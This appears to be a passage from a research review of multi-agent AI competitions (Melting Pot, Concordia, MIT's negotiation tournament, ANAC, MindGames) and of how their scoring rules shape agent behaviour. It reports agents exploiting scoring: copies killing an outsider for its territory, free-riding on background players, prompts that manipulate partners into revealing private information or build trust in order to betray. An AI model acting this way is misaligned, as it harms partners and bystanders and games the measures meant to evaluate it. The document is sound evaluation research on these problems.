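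The ranking was statistically solid. The teams' margins of error hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers left out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The problem was that the organisers had measured the wrong thing, and running more games would not have fixed that.

### Why it paid to kill an outsider

Trivedi and colleagues found that background players often had poor returns when playing alongside the highest-scoring teams. Videos showed one reason in a Territory game, where two copies of an agent killed the only background player and then shared the territory.

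The scoring formula explains why this worked. If a game has N players, of whom the first m belong to the entrant, then:

- entrant's return = (R₁ + … + Rₘ) / m
- social welfare = R₁ + … + R_N

Here Rᵢ is what player i earns. The background players' earnings count towards social welfare but not towards the entrant's return.

Suppose two copies and one stranger divide 30 walls equally for 1,000 steps. In the real game, a painted wall gives its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step once the paint is dry, so each player gets 100 from its ten walls. A player hit twice is out for good, and others can claim its walls. The table shows what happens if the copies kill the stranger at the start, ignoring the time this takes.

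| What the copies do | Each copy earns | Stranger earns | Entrant's return | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the stranger | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Kill the stranger without damaging any walls | 150 | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Kill the stranger and destroy 6 walls | 120 | 0 | 120 | 240 |

In the last row, the entrant's return rises by 20% while social welfare falls by 20%. The attack raises the entrant's return as long as it destroys fewer than ten of the 30 walls. Copies can also avoid fighting each other over the stranger's land, because they all run the same program.

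Some of the contest's scenarios made this especially easy. In one of the public Territory scenarios, eight of the entrant's agents shared the map with a bot that did nothing. Agapiou and colleagues had pointed out that such a bot "can easily be zapped out", leaving the others more territory. They meant the scenario to test whether the remaining players would start fighting over the extra land. But under the contest's scoring, a team could gain by taking the land, even though the organisers had listed "resisting temptation" among the behaviours Territory might bring out.

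Tests before the contest had already suggested that returns might not track cooperation. Agapiou and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the whole group's return and others to maximise their own. The selfish agents scored higher overall, perhaps partly because an agent learns more slowly when its reward depends on what everyone else does. In Clean Up, however, only the agents trained to maximise the group's return did significantly better than random.

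However, a low return for the background players does not prove that an agent behaved badly, because some of those players were aggressors or free-riders whom the organisers wanted agents to resist. This makes the videos important evidence, since they show agents attacking a player for its land. But Trivedi and colleagues describe only a few examples, so it is unclear how much of the top teams' advantage came from such attacks.

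Another example, from a Clean Up game, is less clear-cut because the river did get cleaned. The agents formed a line to recognise each other, started cleaning so that the background players would join in, and then went off to eat apples while the background players did the work.

### Trained agents had similar plans

Trivedi and colleagues found that the failure to cooperate with outsiders was worse among hand-coded agents than among trained ones. They had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between their own group and the background players, and had not planned for hand-coded entries. The teams' descriptions of their methods suggest that many teams that trained agents had aims similar to those of the hand-coding teams but found them harder to achieve.

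The runner-up, a team called rookie, combined reinforcement learning with strategies chosen in advance. Its paper, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-motivation Collaboration*, describes the result as "nuanced cooperation". But the team told the organisers that players in Territory should be "extremely aggressive", and its agents painted walls in a set pattern so that they could spare each other. It tried a similar trick in Allelopathic Harvest, where its agents were meant to turn blue, an unpopular colour. The trick failed because the team had mixed up red and blue in its software, a mistake it noticed only on the last day.

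Another team, Tess-v1, trained its Territory agents with a reward of 1 for killing a player and 0.75 for capturing a wall, so the agents did not have to discover for themselves that violence was advantageous.

MeltingTeam thought it was best in the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. It could not get its agents to tell the two groups apart from the images, so it trained them to cooperate with everybody, which scored better than always defecting. More capable agents would probably find it easier to tell the groups apart, so a contest cannot rely on this difficulty to stop agents from cooperating only with their own group. Some Concordia entrants also tried to use language to recognise their own copies.

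### Did the winners have cooperative skills?

Tešić and colleagues later reanalysed the scores using measurement layouts, the method that the Concordia organisers used to estimate agents' abilities. They started with 16 labels for the cooperative demands of each scenario, then dropped duplicates and labels that were not associated with lower scores. The seven they kept included reciprocity, forgiveness, following conventions and being a visitor.

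The model predicts a team's score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. If a scenario makes a demand, the number is the team's estimated ability to meet it. Otherwise, the number is the team's "base chance", which reflects how well the team does when that demand is absent.

Suppose team A has a base chance of 0.95 but an ability of only 0.6 in reciprocity, while team B has 0.9 for both. The model predicts these scores:

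| | Scenario with no demands | Scenario that demands reciprocity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 | 0.95⁶ × 0.6 ≈ 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Team B | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 | 0.48 |

Team B is better at reciprocity, but team A wins overall because it does very well when cooperation isn't required. Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real results. The higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, but some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and following conventions than some that outscored them.

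They think the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. A high base chance could also come from general skill at the games or from cooperation among copies, because being a visitor is one of the seven demands and copies are in the majority when that demand is absent. The estimates are also uncertain because some demands appeared in only a few scenarios. Still, the analysis makes it hard to treat the contest's ranking as a ranking of cooperative ability.

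### Three lessons, and what Concordia did with them

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons from the contest, and expected its findings to help with the design of Concordia:

- Hand-coded agents had overfitted to the scoring rule more than trained agents had.
- Ranking teams on each substrate would have stopped them from winning by doing well on only a few.
- Using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour.

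Concordia only partly addressed hand-coding, because entrants still wrote their scaffolds by hand. But each agent had to cope with changing situations and characters, so a fixed opening routine would have been much less useful. The organisers also dropped the practice round on held-out scenarios. In the final round, finalists met each other's agents, which nobody could have studied in advance the way they could study a public bot.

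However, Concordia had far fewer held-out scenarios, although Trivedi and colleagues had recommended more varied ones. Some Concordia agents may still have been overfitted.

The organisers did more to address teams that excelled at only a few games. In Melting Pot, the top two teams did very well on a few substrates and very badly on others. They could still finish on top because scores had no upper limit. A team that scored 3 on one substrate and 0.7 on the other three would average 1.275 and beat a team that scored 1.1 on all four. If the organisers had ranked the teams on each substrate, the second team would have placed higher on three of the four.

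Concordia's Elo ratings and voting methods have much the same effect, because the size of a win does not affect the results. But they do not give each substrate equal weight, so an agent could still gain from being good at the substrate with the most scenarios. The organisers chose Elo for a different reason, so they may have solved this problem partly by accident.

The organisers did not use several measures of welfare to rank entrants. Smith and colleagues report Elo and several voting methods, but these are all calculated from the returns of the entrants' own agents. A language model also rated the agents for fairness and empathy, but its ratings did not affect who won.

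*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) had already proposed a second measure, which would check whether the background players earned less when new agents arrived and whether any gains or losses were shared fairly among them. In the Territory example, the first check would have shown the stranger's earnings falling from 100 to 0. The organisers could have applied that check only in scenarios with peaceful partners, to avoid penalising agents for standing up to aggressors.

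Concordia's final round may have given agents a new reason to harm others. If the organisers compared the returns of finalists who had played in the same game, an agent could win a comparison by lowering its partner's return instead of raising its own. For example, if a deal was worth 1 coin to a merchant and 2 to its partner, the merchant could ruin the deal and draw the comparison instead of losing it.

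## Competitions in negotiation and social reasoning

Melting Pot and Concordia ranked agents by their own returns, so a team could win without making its partners better off. Other competitions have counted joint gains, measured the partner's satisfaction, or recorded only who won. Some also tested things that Concordia left out, such as training the language model or competing for a partner.

### Warmth and dominance in MIT's competition

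In February 2025, researchers at MIT held an online tournament for AI negotiators. Entrants came from more than 40 countries, according to *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Each entrant wrote a prompt telling a language model how to negotiate. Nobody had to write code, and about a fifth of the entrants had no computer science experience.

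Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The organisers told the model to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation and to follow only the entrant's advice. Differences between agents therefore came mainly from the entrants' prompts, much as differences in Concordia came from the scaffolds.

In the first round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract, as Walsh describes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations over the two rounds. An agent played each of the final tasks 392 times, and the organisers found that the rankings settled after about 200 negotiations.

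The chair sale resembles Concordia's haggling over fruit because the two sides negotiate only the price. The contracts cover several issues, so both sides can also gain by conceding on one issue in return for another. A tenant who needs to move in quickly might agree to a higher rent in exchange for an earlier move-in date if the landlord cares mostly about money.

The organisers scored four things:

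- **Value claimed** is what the agent got for itself. For furniture, this is how much the price improved on the agent's best alternative. For contracts, it is the agent's points, up to 3,500, with 500 if there was no deal.
- **Value created** is the two sides' combined points, which the organisers counted only for contracts.
- **Partner satisfaction** comes from a questionnaire about the fairness of the negotiation, the relationship, the process and the outcome. The partner's agent filled it in.
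- **Efficiency** is the number of messages, with fewer being better.

They also had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (being firm and pushing one's own interests). A prompt can score high on both. The table shows how much more value an agent claimed, on average, if its prompt scored 50 points higher on one of these scales. "Unclear" means the effect was not statistically significant.

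| Task | Average value claimed | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | Unclear | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | Unclear | +28 |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | Unclear | Unclear |

Warm agents claimed more in every task because they reached more deals, although they usually got slightly less from each one. In the rental task, 63% of negotiations ended in a deal. Given the average of 1,900 points, a deal must have been worth about 2,700 points to each side, compared with 500 for walking away. Raising the share of deals by ten percentage points would therefore add about 220 points, nearly the whole effect of warmth in the table. The lower value of warm agents' deals may partly reflect difficult deals that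 a tougher agent would have failed to close.

The same is true of value created. In the rental task, 50 more points of warmth was associated with about 520 more joint points overall, but with no clear difference among the negotiations that ended in a deal. Warm agents reached deals more often but did not find better trades between issues.

Partner satisfaction also depended mostly on whether there was a deal. In the rental task, partners rated their satisfaction at about 5.6 on average after a deal, on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 7. The overall average was 4.4, which implies an average of about 2.3 without a deal. Among completed rental deals, an extra 50 points of warmth raised satisfaction by less than 0.02. So the questionnaire added less information to the other measures than its wording suggests.

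Dominance had a smaller and less consistent effect. It helped agents get a better price for the chair and more points from completed employment deals, but dominant agents had longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal. MIT Sloan gives the example of The Art of the Deal, an agent prompted to use ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 combined the two styles. It was prompted to build rapport above all else and then use what it had learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well on deals, value and partner satisfaction.

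Entrants chose their own prompts, and those who wrote warmer ones may also have written clearer ones, so these results don't prove that adding warm words to a prompt improves it. Warmth and dominance together explained only about 1% of the variation in points between individual rental negotiations, and less between employment negotiations. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal.

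Another limitation is that the partners rating their satisfaction were language models. The organisers tested such ratings by having a model read the transcripts of 228 negotiations, each from the side of a person who had already rated it. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings and accounted for about a third of their variation. That is enough to compare large groups of agents, but not to predict how a particular person would feel.

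Many entrants had expected tough agents to win. Among the 157 who entered both rounds, agents were on average less warm and more dominant in the second round, even though warmer agents had tended to do better in the first.

The prompt for the overall winner, NegoMate, instructed the model to work out its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before making offers, and to keep this reasoning hidden from its partner. NegoMate earned more points from the contracts than any other agent and had the second-highest partner satisfaction.

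Some entries did well by manipulating the other model instead of bargaining with it. One of the best at claiming value tricked its partners into revealing private information. It was in the bottom 12% for partner satisfaction, which lowered its overall rank, though Concordia's ranking would not have penalised it for this.

Unlike Concordia, the MIT competition could show that an agent was good at taking value but bad at leaving its partner satisfied. But agents negotiated each task with no memory of earlier dealings, so they had no reputation to protect and no promises to keep later. Concordia's longer situations were a better test of how agents handled reputation and promises.

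### Bargaining without conversation

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), agents traditionally exchange formal offers and do not chat, which separates bargaining skill from skill with words. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that the competition began in 2010 with seven participants and has since had more than 850. The 2025 edition drew 142 researchers in 42 teams, who competed for €2,500.

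In one of its two leagues, the Automated Negotiation League, a "center agent" negotiated with one partner after another, and its score depended on the combination of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter bargains with several employers over salary and office days, and only the best offer counts. In another, a buyer wants a total of, say, ten units from several sellers. If it has already bought six, it wants only four from the next seller.

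Choosing a deal is difficult because the best one depends on deals the agent has not yet made. If there are 20 possible deals with each of five partners, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. Running out of memory was the entrants' biggest problem.

Two agents tied for first place with a score of 0.399, and they dealt with this problem in opposite ways. RUFL looked a limited number of steps ahead and estimated how likely each future outcome was, using a formula called a softmax:

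P(outcome i) = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

Here vᵢ is the expected value of outcome i, and the temperature T controls how strongly the agent favours high-value outcomes. With T = 0.2 and two outcomes worth 0.8 and 0.4, the agent would give the better one a probability of 88%. The other winner, SAC Agent, acted as if there would be no further deals. It used reinforcement learning to decide how quickly to lower its demands.

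In the Supply Chain Management League, agents run factories that buy materials and sell products, negotiating with many suppliers and customers at once. The score is profit. Agents pay penalties if they fail to deliver what they promised. In the simpler OneShot track, goods perish at the end of each day. In the Standard track, factories can store goods for a fee, and agents also negotiate delivery dates.

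For the second year in a row, the winners of both tracks relied on rules of thumb designed for this market instead of complex models of their opponents. The Standard winner, AS0, refused prices below its expected manufacturing and storage costs. One of three joint winners in OneShot, CostAverseAgent, put avoiding losses ahead of making profits. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest that robustness and low costs matter most in such a volatile market. This makes sense, because a price floor works against any opponent, while an agent with many partners learns little about each and can end up with penalties or unsold goods if it predicts wrongly.

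Simple rules can also win because the task is too easy. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) cites work by de Jonge on MiCRO, a strategy that does no learning or opponent modelling. MiCRO beat the strongest agents from four ANAC editions by exploiting regularities in the competition's standard bargaining problems. A simple agent's win is therefore weak evidence about the value of understanding one's opponent until somebody has checked how predictable the problems were.

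AlmostEqualAgent, another joint winner in OneShot, tried to share gains proportionally so that it could reach agreements quickly. It tied for first even though its score counted only its own profit, so fair sharing was at least compatible with winning. But the top four scores were so close, from 1.0892 to 1.0915, that fair sharing had no clear advantage.

ANAC runs every year and publishes its agents' code, so it can also measure progress. From 2020, every finalist in the supply-chain league could outperform the previous year's winner. This began to change in 2025, when the 2024 OneShot winner again had the highest score and the 2024 Standard winner lost only to AS0. Concordia was held once, in 2024, so its results cannot show whether the field is improving.

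For 2026, ANAC planned a league that rewards deception. Aydoğan and colleagues say that an agent's score would depend on its deal and on how well it misled its opponent, and that the league aimed to study deception and defences against it. ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results* probably comes from this league, judging by agent names such as DecepTor and HalucinatorAgent2026. It covers 40 agents and 25,600 negotiations. ChangAgent led with an average of 5,154 points, ahead of AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092. The 62-point gap is smaller than its standard error of roughly 81, so luck could explain the order. Over five runs, ChangAgent came first three times and AgentNexus_2.0 twice. ANAC gives each agent a single score, so it is unclear whether the leaders made better deals or misled their opponents more effectively.

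The other new league pits agents against people. In a pilot at the 2025 conference, attendees played 1,456 negotiations against agents over trade goods, survival tools and groceries. The organisers expected the full league to use language models. The website of SCML, the supply-chain league, listed 15 June 2026 as the deadline for entries and August for announcing the winners. The human-agent league could provide evidence of how well agents deal with humans, which Concordia lacked.

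### MindGames and the difference a partner makes

The MindGames competition at NeurIPS 2025 covered social reasoning more broadly, including working out what others know and are likely to do. It attracted 944 agents from 76 teams. Unlike Concordia, it let teams choose and train their own language models. The "Efficient" division allowed only open models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and the "Unlimited" division had no limit. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes four games, which differ a lot in how much they reward cooperation.

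- **Colonel Blotto** is purely adversarial. Two players secretly divide 20 units between three battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the round.
- **Secret Mafia** sets two hidden mafia members against four other players. The mafia kill someone each night, and by day everyone argues about whom to vote out. The mafia win by deceiving the others.
- **Codenames** has two teams of two. One player gives a one-word clue, and the teammate guesses which words on the board it refers to. Teammates have the same interests, but the teams compete.
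- **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma** has three players, who talk and then choose whether to cooperate with each of the others.

The last game sounds closest to Concordia, but its reward rule changes the incentives. In each pair, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. At the end, all players tied for the highest score, or the single leader, get a reward of +1, and everyone else gets −1. The table shows some possible results after five rounds.

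| What the players do | Points for A, B and C | Final rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone always cooperates | 30, 30, 30 | +1, +1, +1 |
| Everyone always defects | 10, 10, 10 | +1, +1, +1 |
| Everyone cooperates until A defects in the last round | 34, 27, 27 | +1, −1, −1 |
| A and B cooperate with each other, and all other choices are to defect | 20, 20, 10 | +1, +1, −1 |

When everyone cooperates, each player gets three times as many points as when everyone defects, but the same reward. An agent therefore gains nothing by making the group better off. It needs to avoid falling behind, for example by teaming up with one player against the other. A player who always defects can still lose, as C does in the last row.

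This may explain why RLGaming, a team of researchers from Taiwan, did so badly at this game in the Efficient division. After training, its agents tended to defect constantly, and its entry won only 1.9% of 257 games. Under this rule, cooperation was mainly useful for setting up a win. In the Unlimited division, the team used GPT-5 with instructions that included winning the others' trust before betraying them, and two of its entries won 69% and 86% of their games.

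The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, which resembles Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is and handles games with more than two players. Every agent started at 25. The table gives final ratings for the top three teams in the Efficient division, all of which used models with 8 billion parameters.

| Team | Model | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's Dilemma | Codenames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
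| In2AI | Qwen3-8B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 26.6 | 34.2 |
| STARS | Qwen3-8B | 31.8 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
| RLGaming | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.2 | 25.8 |

In2AI won easily overall, but most of its lead came from the first two games. In Codenames, the one game where an agent had to work with a teammate, In2AI was slightly behind RLGaming, but within the margin of error. One possible reason is that training taught In2AI's agent to beat opponents more than to understand partners. Another is that even an excellent Codenames player will often lose when paired with another team's weak agent, which narrows the gaps between ratings. The organisers could distinguish between these explanations by pairing each agent with the same set of teammates.

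In2AI also won the Unlimited division's contest across these three games with the same 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 38.0, ahead of RLGaming's GPT-5 entry on 37.1. The team trained its model by reinforcement learning, first against the open model gpt-oss-120B and later against several of the strongest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Part of its method dealt with deciding who deserves credit, a problem that any cooperative agent faces. If an agent gave a valid clue but its teammate's answer was unreadable, the program left the clue out of training because it couldn't tell whether the clue was good. It kept illegal moves in training and penalized them. After each game, the program traced rewards back to the decisions that led to them.

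STARS did no training. Its agent wrote and ran small programs, for example to check that an allocation of units was legal or to remove clues that pointed to an opponent's word. RLGaming trained its model on games played by rule-based agents, reinforcement-learning agents and larger language models.

When RLGaming added memory and deduction steps to its Secret Mafia agent, an 8-billion-parameter model, the win rate fell from 25% to 17%. It rose to 45% after the team trained the model on games played by gpt-oss-120B. Tungsten also found that a memory module made its 8-billion-parameter agent worse. These results support the idea that the elaborate self-questioning of J7_se7en, Concordia's lowest-rated entry, overloaded its small model. Concordia's entrants could not have trained Gemma 2 to use such a scaffold, because the rules fixed the model.

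In Secret Mafia, Revac_8 won the Unlimited division, winning 83% of its 52 games. It ran on GPT-5-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. Revac_8 kept a record of who had accused, defended or voted against whom, and it chose a tone for each message, such as aggressive or withdrawn. RLGaming won the Efficient division, winning 73% of its 130 games.

These rankings are hard to interpret because so many agents made illegal moves. RLGaming's winning agent made mistakes in only four of its 130 games, but its opponents made them in 129. In 61 of those games, an opponent's mistake was serious enough to count as a forfeit. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly reflects which agents survived other agents' errors. The problem was milder in Codenames, where an illegal clue ended 39% of games in the final stage.

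The Prisoner's Dilemma had no recorded errors, partly because the software replaced any invalid choice with "cooperate", so an agent that failed to give a readable answer looked cooperative. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how often each agent and its opponents make errors. They suggest treating a ranking as a measure of robustness if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failed game ends before its halfway point. Concordia's organisers could apply a similar check to their logs.

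### How newer models bargain

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares several frontier language models with 216 people in the same multi-player trading games. The models and the people achieved similar total gains within their own groups, though the models traded more conservatively. Custom-built statistical agents did better than both. Others often rejected their aggressive proposals, but the gains from accepted ones more than compensated. In the MIT competition, by contrast, rejection was the main reason tough agents did poorly. Tough bargaining can work if the agent calculates well and a rejected offer does not end the negotiation.

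Purpose-built programs also did well in a tournament that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues reported in November 2026. The researchers simulated a freight market, in which shippers hire carriers to move their goods. They built nine kinds of negotiator, using methods that included fixed rules, search, mathematical optimisation and two forms of machine learning. Each shipper negotiated with every carrier at once, with six turns per side.

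The program then matched shippers with carriers, so an agreement did not guarantee business. Shippers preferred the lowest agreed price and carriers the highest. If a shipper and a carrier had a deal with each other, the matching never left both with a result they liked less than that deal. For example, a carrier that talked a shipper up to $2,000 could lose the business to a rival that had agreed to $1,800. Anyone left without a match earned nothing.

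This adds the skill of attracting partners, which Concordia's organisers wanted to encourage but which is hard to see in a two-person negotiation. One agent had been trained by reinforcement learning on isolated negotiations. As a carrier, it beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce, it found a partner in only 16% of markets, compared with 62% when the market was balanced. Like Concordia's change of winner in the final round, this shows that testing an agent under only one set of conditions can be misleading.

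De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also entered nine language models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest purpose-built negotiators, and the other four had no clear winner. The best of them, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, had the highest average profit of the 12 participants in its test as a shipper, but its lead was not statistically significant. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found a partner only 2.5% of the time, because it often exceeded the 90-second limit on the researchers' single-GPU workstation.

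This is good evidence that small and medium-sized models, asked directly for a price, lose to programs designed for a particular market. The best models of late 2026 did not take part, so it is weak evidence about them. The slow model also failed more because of the computer than because of its bargaining. A more capable agent could write its own pricing program and use language only where it helps, much as STARS did in MindGames with an 8-billion-parameter model.

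### What each scoring rule rewards

An invented rental negotiation shows how much the scoring rule matters. The table lists four possible results for a tenant's agent, with each side's gains in points above what it would have without a deal.

| Result | Agent's gain | Partner's gain | Joint gain | Product of gains | Agent beats partner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargain | 70 | 10 | 80 | 700 | Yes |
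| Trade between issues | 60 | 60 | 120 | 3,600 | Tie |
| Generous deal | 30 | 80 | 110 | 2,400 | No |
| Spoiled deal | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Yes |

Scoring agents by individual profit, as ANAC's supply-chain league does and Concordia in effect does, favours the hard bargain if the partner accepts it. If the agent could always get the trade instead, the hard bargain would earn more on average only if partners accepted it more than 86% of the time (60/70). A profit rule can therefore reward reasonable behaviour when partners are free to leave, as they were in the MIT competition. It gives much less protection to a partner who cannot leave, such as the stranger whom Melting Pot's agents killed for its territory.

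**Joint gain** ranks the trade first because it is the best result for the two sides together. It ranks the generous deal second, although the agent gets less than half of what it could have had. This does not fit the Cooperative AI Foundation's definition of cooperative intelligence, which requires an agent to achieve its own goals too. Joint gain also depends on the units. If the organisers multiplied the landlord's points by ten, the generous deal would have the highest total.

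**Partner satisfaction** favours the generous deal if satisfaction depends on what the partner gets. It can discourage exploitation that a profit rule would not penalise, as it did in the MIT competition. But an agent can also raise it by giving away too much or by flattering the partner into liking a bad deal. A language model acting as the partner may be especially easy to please, like the judge in Concordia's logs that praised a polite but unsuccessful buyer.

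**Win rate** scores the hard bargain and the spoiled deal equally because the agent beats its partner in both, even though it gets 70 points in one and 10 in the other. This rule suits Colonel Blotto, where there is nothing to share. In a mixed-motive game, it makes partners into rivals and can reward an agent for destroying value, as long as its partner loses more. MindGames had this problem in its Prisoner's Dilemma, and Concordia's final may have had it too.

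The product of gains comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It is highest for the trade and falls to zero if either side gains nothing, so an agent cannot score well by exploiting its partner or by giving everything away. It also avoids the problem with units, because multiplying one side's points by ten multiplies every product by ten, so their order doesn't change. Aydoğan and colleagues say the Automated Negotiation League used distance from Nash's solution alongside individual results. To use the product, organisers need to know what each side would get without a deal, which is easy to work out for the sale of a chair but harder for a strike or an evening at the pub.

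Organisers can also report several measures separately. The GLEE competition at NeurIPS 2026 builds on a set of two-player games in which agents bargain, negotiate and persuade each other in ordinary language. The underlying framework measures an agent's own gain separately from the efficiency and fairness of the outcome.

To name one winner, however, organisers must decide how much each measure counts. In the MIT competition, NegoMate would have done well under many weightings, because it was strong in points, joint value and partner satisfaction. The agent that tricked its partners would have ranked much higher if the organisers had counted only the value it claimed.

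## Who took part, and what frontier developers did

The Concordia Contest attracted about a third as many people as the Melting Pot contest had a year earlier, although about the same number of teams reached the final evaluation. Google DeepMind helped build and fund both contests, but other frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, played almost no visible part.

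### Fewer people, as many finalists

| | Melting Pot, 2023 | Concordia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Over 600 | 197 |
| Teams taking part | Over 100 | Unknown |
| Teams that submitted agents during development | 73 | Unknown |
| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | 25 |
| Submissions allowed per day during development | 2 | 1 |
| Prize money | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The prize money was the same, so it can't explain the difference in turnout. Participant totals can mislead because some organisers count everyone who signs up and others count only people who do some work. Finalist counts are easier to compare. Trivedi and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of the Melting Pot teams reached the final evaluation.

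Concordia's 878 submission attempts suggest that it had a core of fairly committed participants. If the 25 final teams had made all the attempts, they would have averaged about 35 each over two months, or roughly one every two days.

### Who the entrants were

Smith and colleagues give affiliations for 70 people, taken from the post-contest survey and a list of notable contributors. The table counts each person once and lists Aliaksei Korshuk, who gave both a company and a university, under companies.

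| Affiliation | People |
|---|---|
| University | 38 |
| Independent | 22 |
| Company | 5 |
| Other research organisation | 5 |

The University of Toronto and the Communication University of China each had six people on the list, more than any other institution. The company entrants came from Bancolombia, a Colombian bank, and from the technology firms Coframe, Companoid Labs and Herbert Computer. The list includes three people from Bancolombia and four from the Universidad de los Andes, and an agent named after both institutions came ninth in the first round. Nobody on the list gave a frontier developer as an affiliation.

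Some of the people listed as "independent" were probably academics. The winner, Taehun Cha, is listed that way but was a PhD candidate at Korea University. The list also leaves out 127 of the 197 participants. People who did well or answered the survey were more likely to be on it, so it can't show what share of all entrants came from universities or companies.

All three prizes went to people who entered alone, and the two honourable mentions went to teams of two and three. A contest about scaffolds suits individuals and small teams because one person can write a scaffold without paying to train a model.

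### The computing credits

The Cooperative AI Foundation reported $33,000 in computing support, about two-thirds of the $50,000 it had offered. Google DeepMind's co-sponsorship made the support possible. An equal split would have given each final team $1,320.

The foundation does not explain the difference. Most teams that answered the survey said a lack of computing power had held them back, so a lack of need was probably not the cause. Some of those teams may not have qualified for the credits. Others may have missed the 5 October deadline, which came only 17 days after the contest's advertised start, before many teams could have known how much computing they would need.

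### What developers built and paid for

Google DeepMind co-sponsored the contest, and its researchers led the development of the Concordia library. Seven of the 14 organisers listed on the Cooperative AI Foundation's contest page worked at Google DeepMind.

Another organiser, Akbir Khan, was a researcher at Anthropic and a PhD student at University College London. Khan also co-wrote the report on Melting Pot, which likewise listed Anthropic as Khan's affiliation. But Anthropic sponsored neither contest, and none of the organisers who wrote Concordia's final report was from the company. One employee's involvement is weak evidence that Anthropic itself took an interest. No other frontier developer appears among Concordia's organisers or sponsors.

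### No flagship models in the contest

Under the rules, developers could not enter their best models. Every agent used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google rather than one of the company's flagships.

Entrants could test their scaffolds on most other language models during development, but the official results cover only Gemma 2. In MindGames, some teams entered agents that ran on GPT-5, though the teams chose that model themselves and OpenAI did not enter it.

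After the contest, a developer could still have tested its own models on the released scenarios and agents, but there appears to be no published test of this kind.

### Who uses the results

One sign of a test's influence is whether people use it to compare new models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, looked at the hundreds of benchmarks on leaderboards such as Artificial Analysis, LLM Stats and Vellum in April 2026. They found only two entries that dealt with multi-agent systems: Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and a group of knowledge tests about finance.

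Neither Concordia nor Melting Pot had become a standard way to compare models on these leaderboard sites. This is indirect evidence of what developers did, since a company may run tests that never reach a public leaderboard. But a customer choosing between models would have found almost nothing there about how well they deal with other agents.

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, cites the contest as an example of using Concordia to compare AI systems. But four of the paper's nine authors had helped to organise the contest, so the citation is weak evidence of the contest's influence on people who were not already involved.

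### Concordia 2.0

The 2025 paper also explains the redesign behind Concordia 2.0, which the Cooperative AI Foundation announced on its blog on 21 August 2025. The new version borrows from video game engines. Everything that acts in a simulation is now an "entity", which is little more than a name and a collection of components. A component might store memories, make plans or keep a company's accounts.

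Entities choose their actions much as the contest's agents did. The game master is now also an entity, so users can change it the same way they change a player. They can give the game master strict rules in code for a test, or leave more to the language model for a story. Users can also let players act at any time, as people do on social media, instead of in turns or all at once. With ready-made entities, users can set up a simulation without writing new components.

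This design should also make it easier to test an agent's components one at a time. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend swapping or adding components to find out why an agent fails at a task such as negotiation.

The redesign also makes the contest harder to repeat exactly. The organisers used version 1.8.9, which is still available, but researchers may have to adapt the contest's agents to use them with the new version.

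### More use of the library than of the contest

Researchers have kept using Concordia, mostly to simulate people and institutions rather than to measure cooperation. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) recreates laboratory experiments from social psychology, with a game master that enforces the experimental procedure. It uses Gemma 2, a model released nearly two years earlier.

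*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) tests several language models in simulated governments. The agents play institutions such as a treasury or a parliament under communist, socialist or federal rules, and a separate language model checks the transcripts for corruption. The game master includes a check that stops one agent from forcing another to act. The study resembles the contest in testing how agents behave when they have power over one another, but it uses its own situations and scoring.

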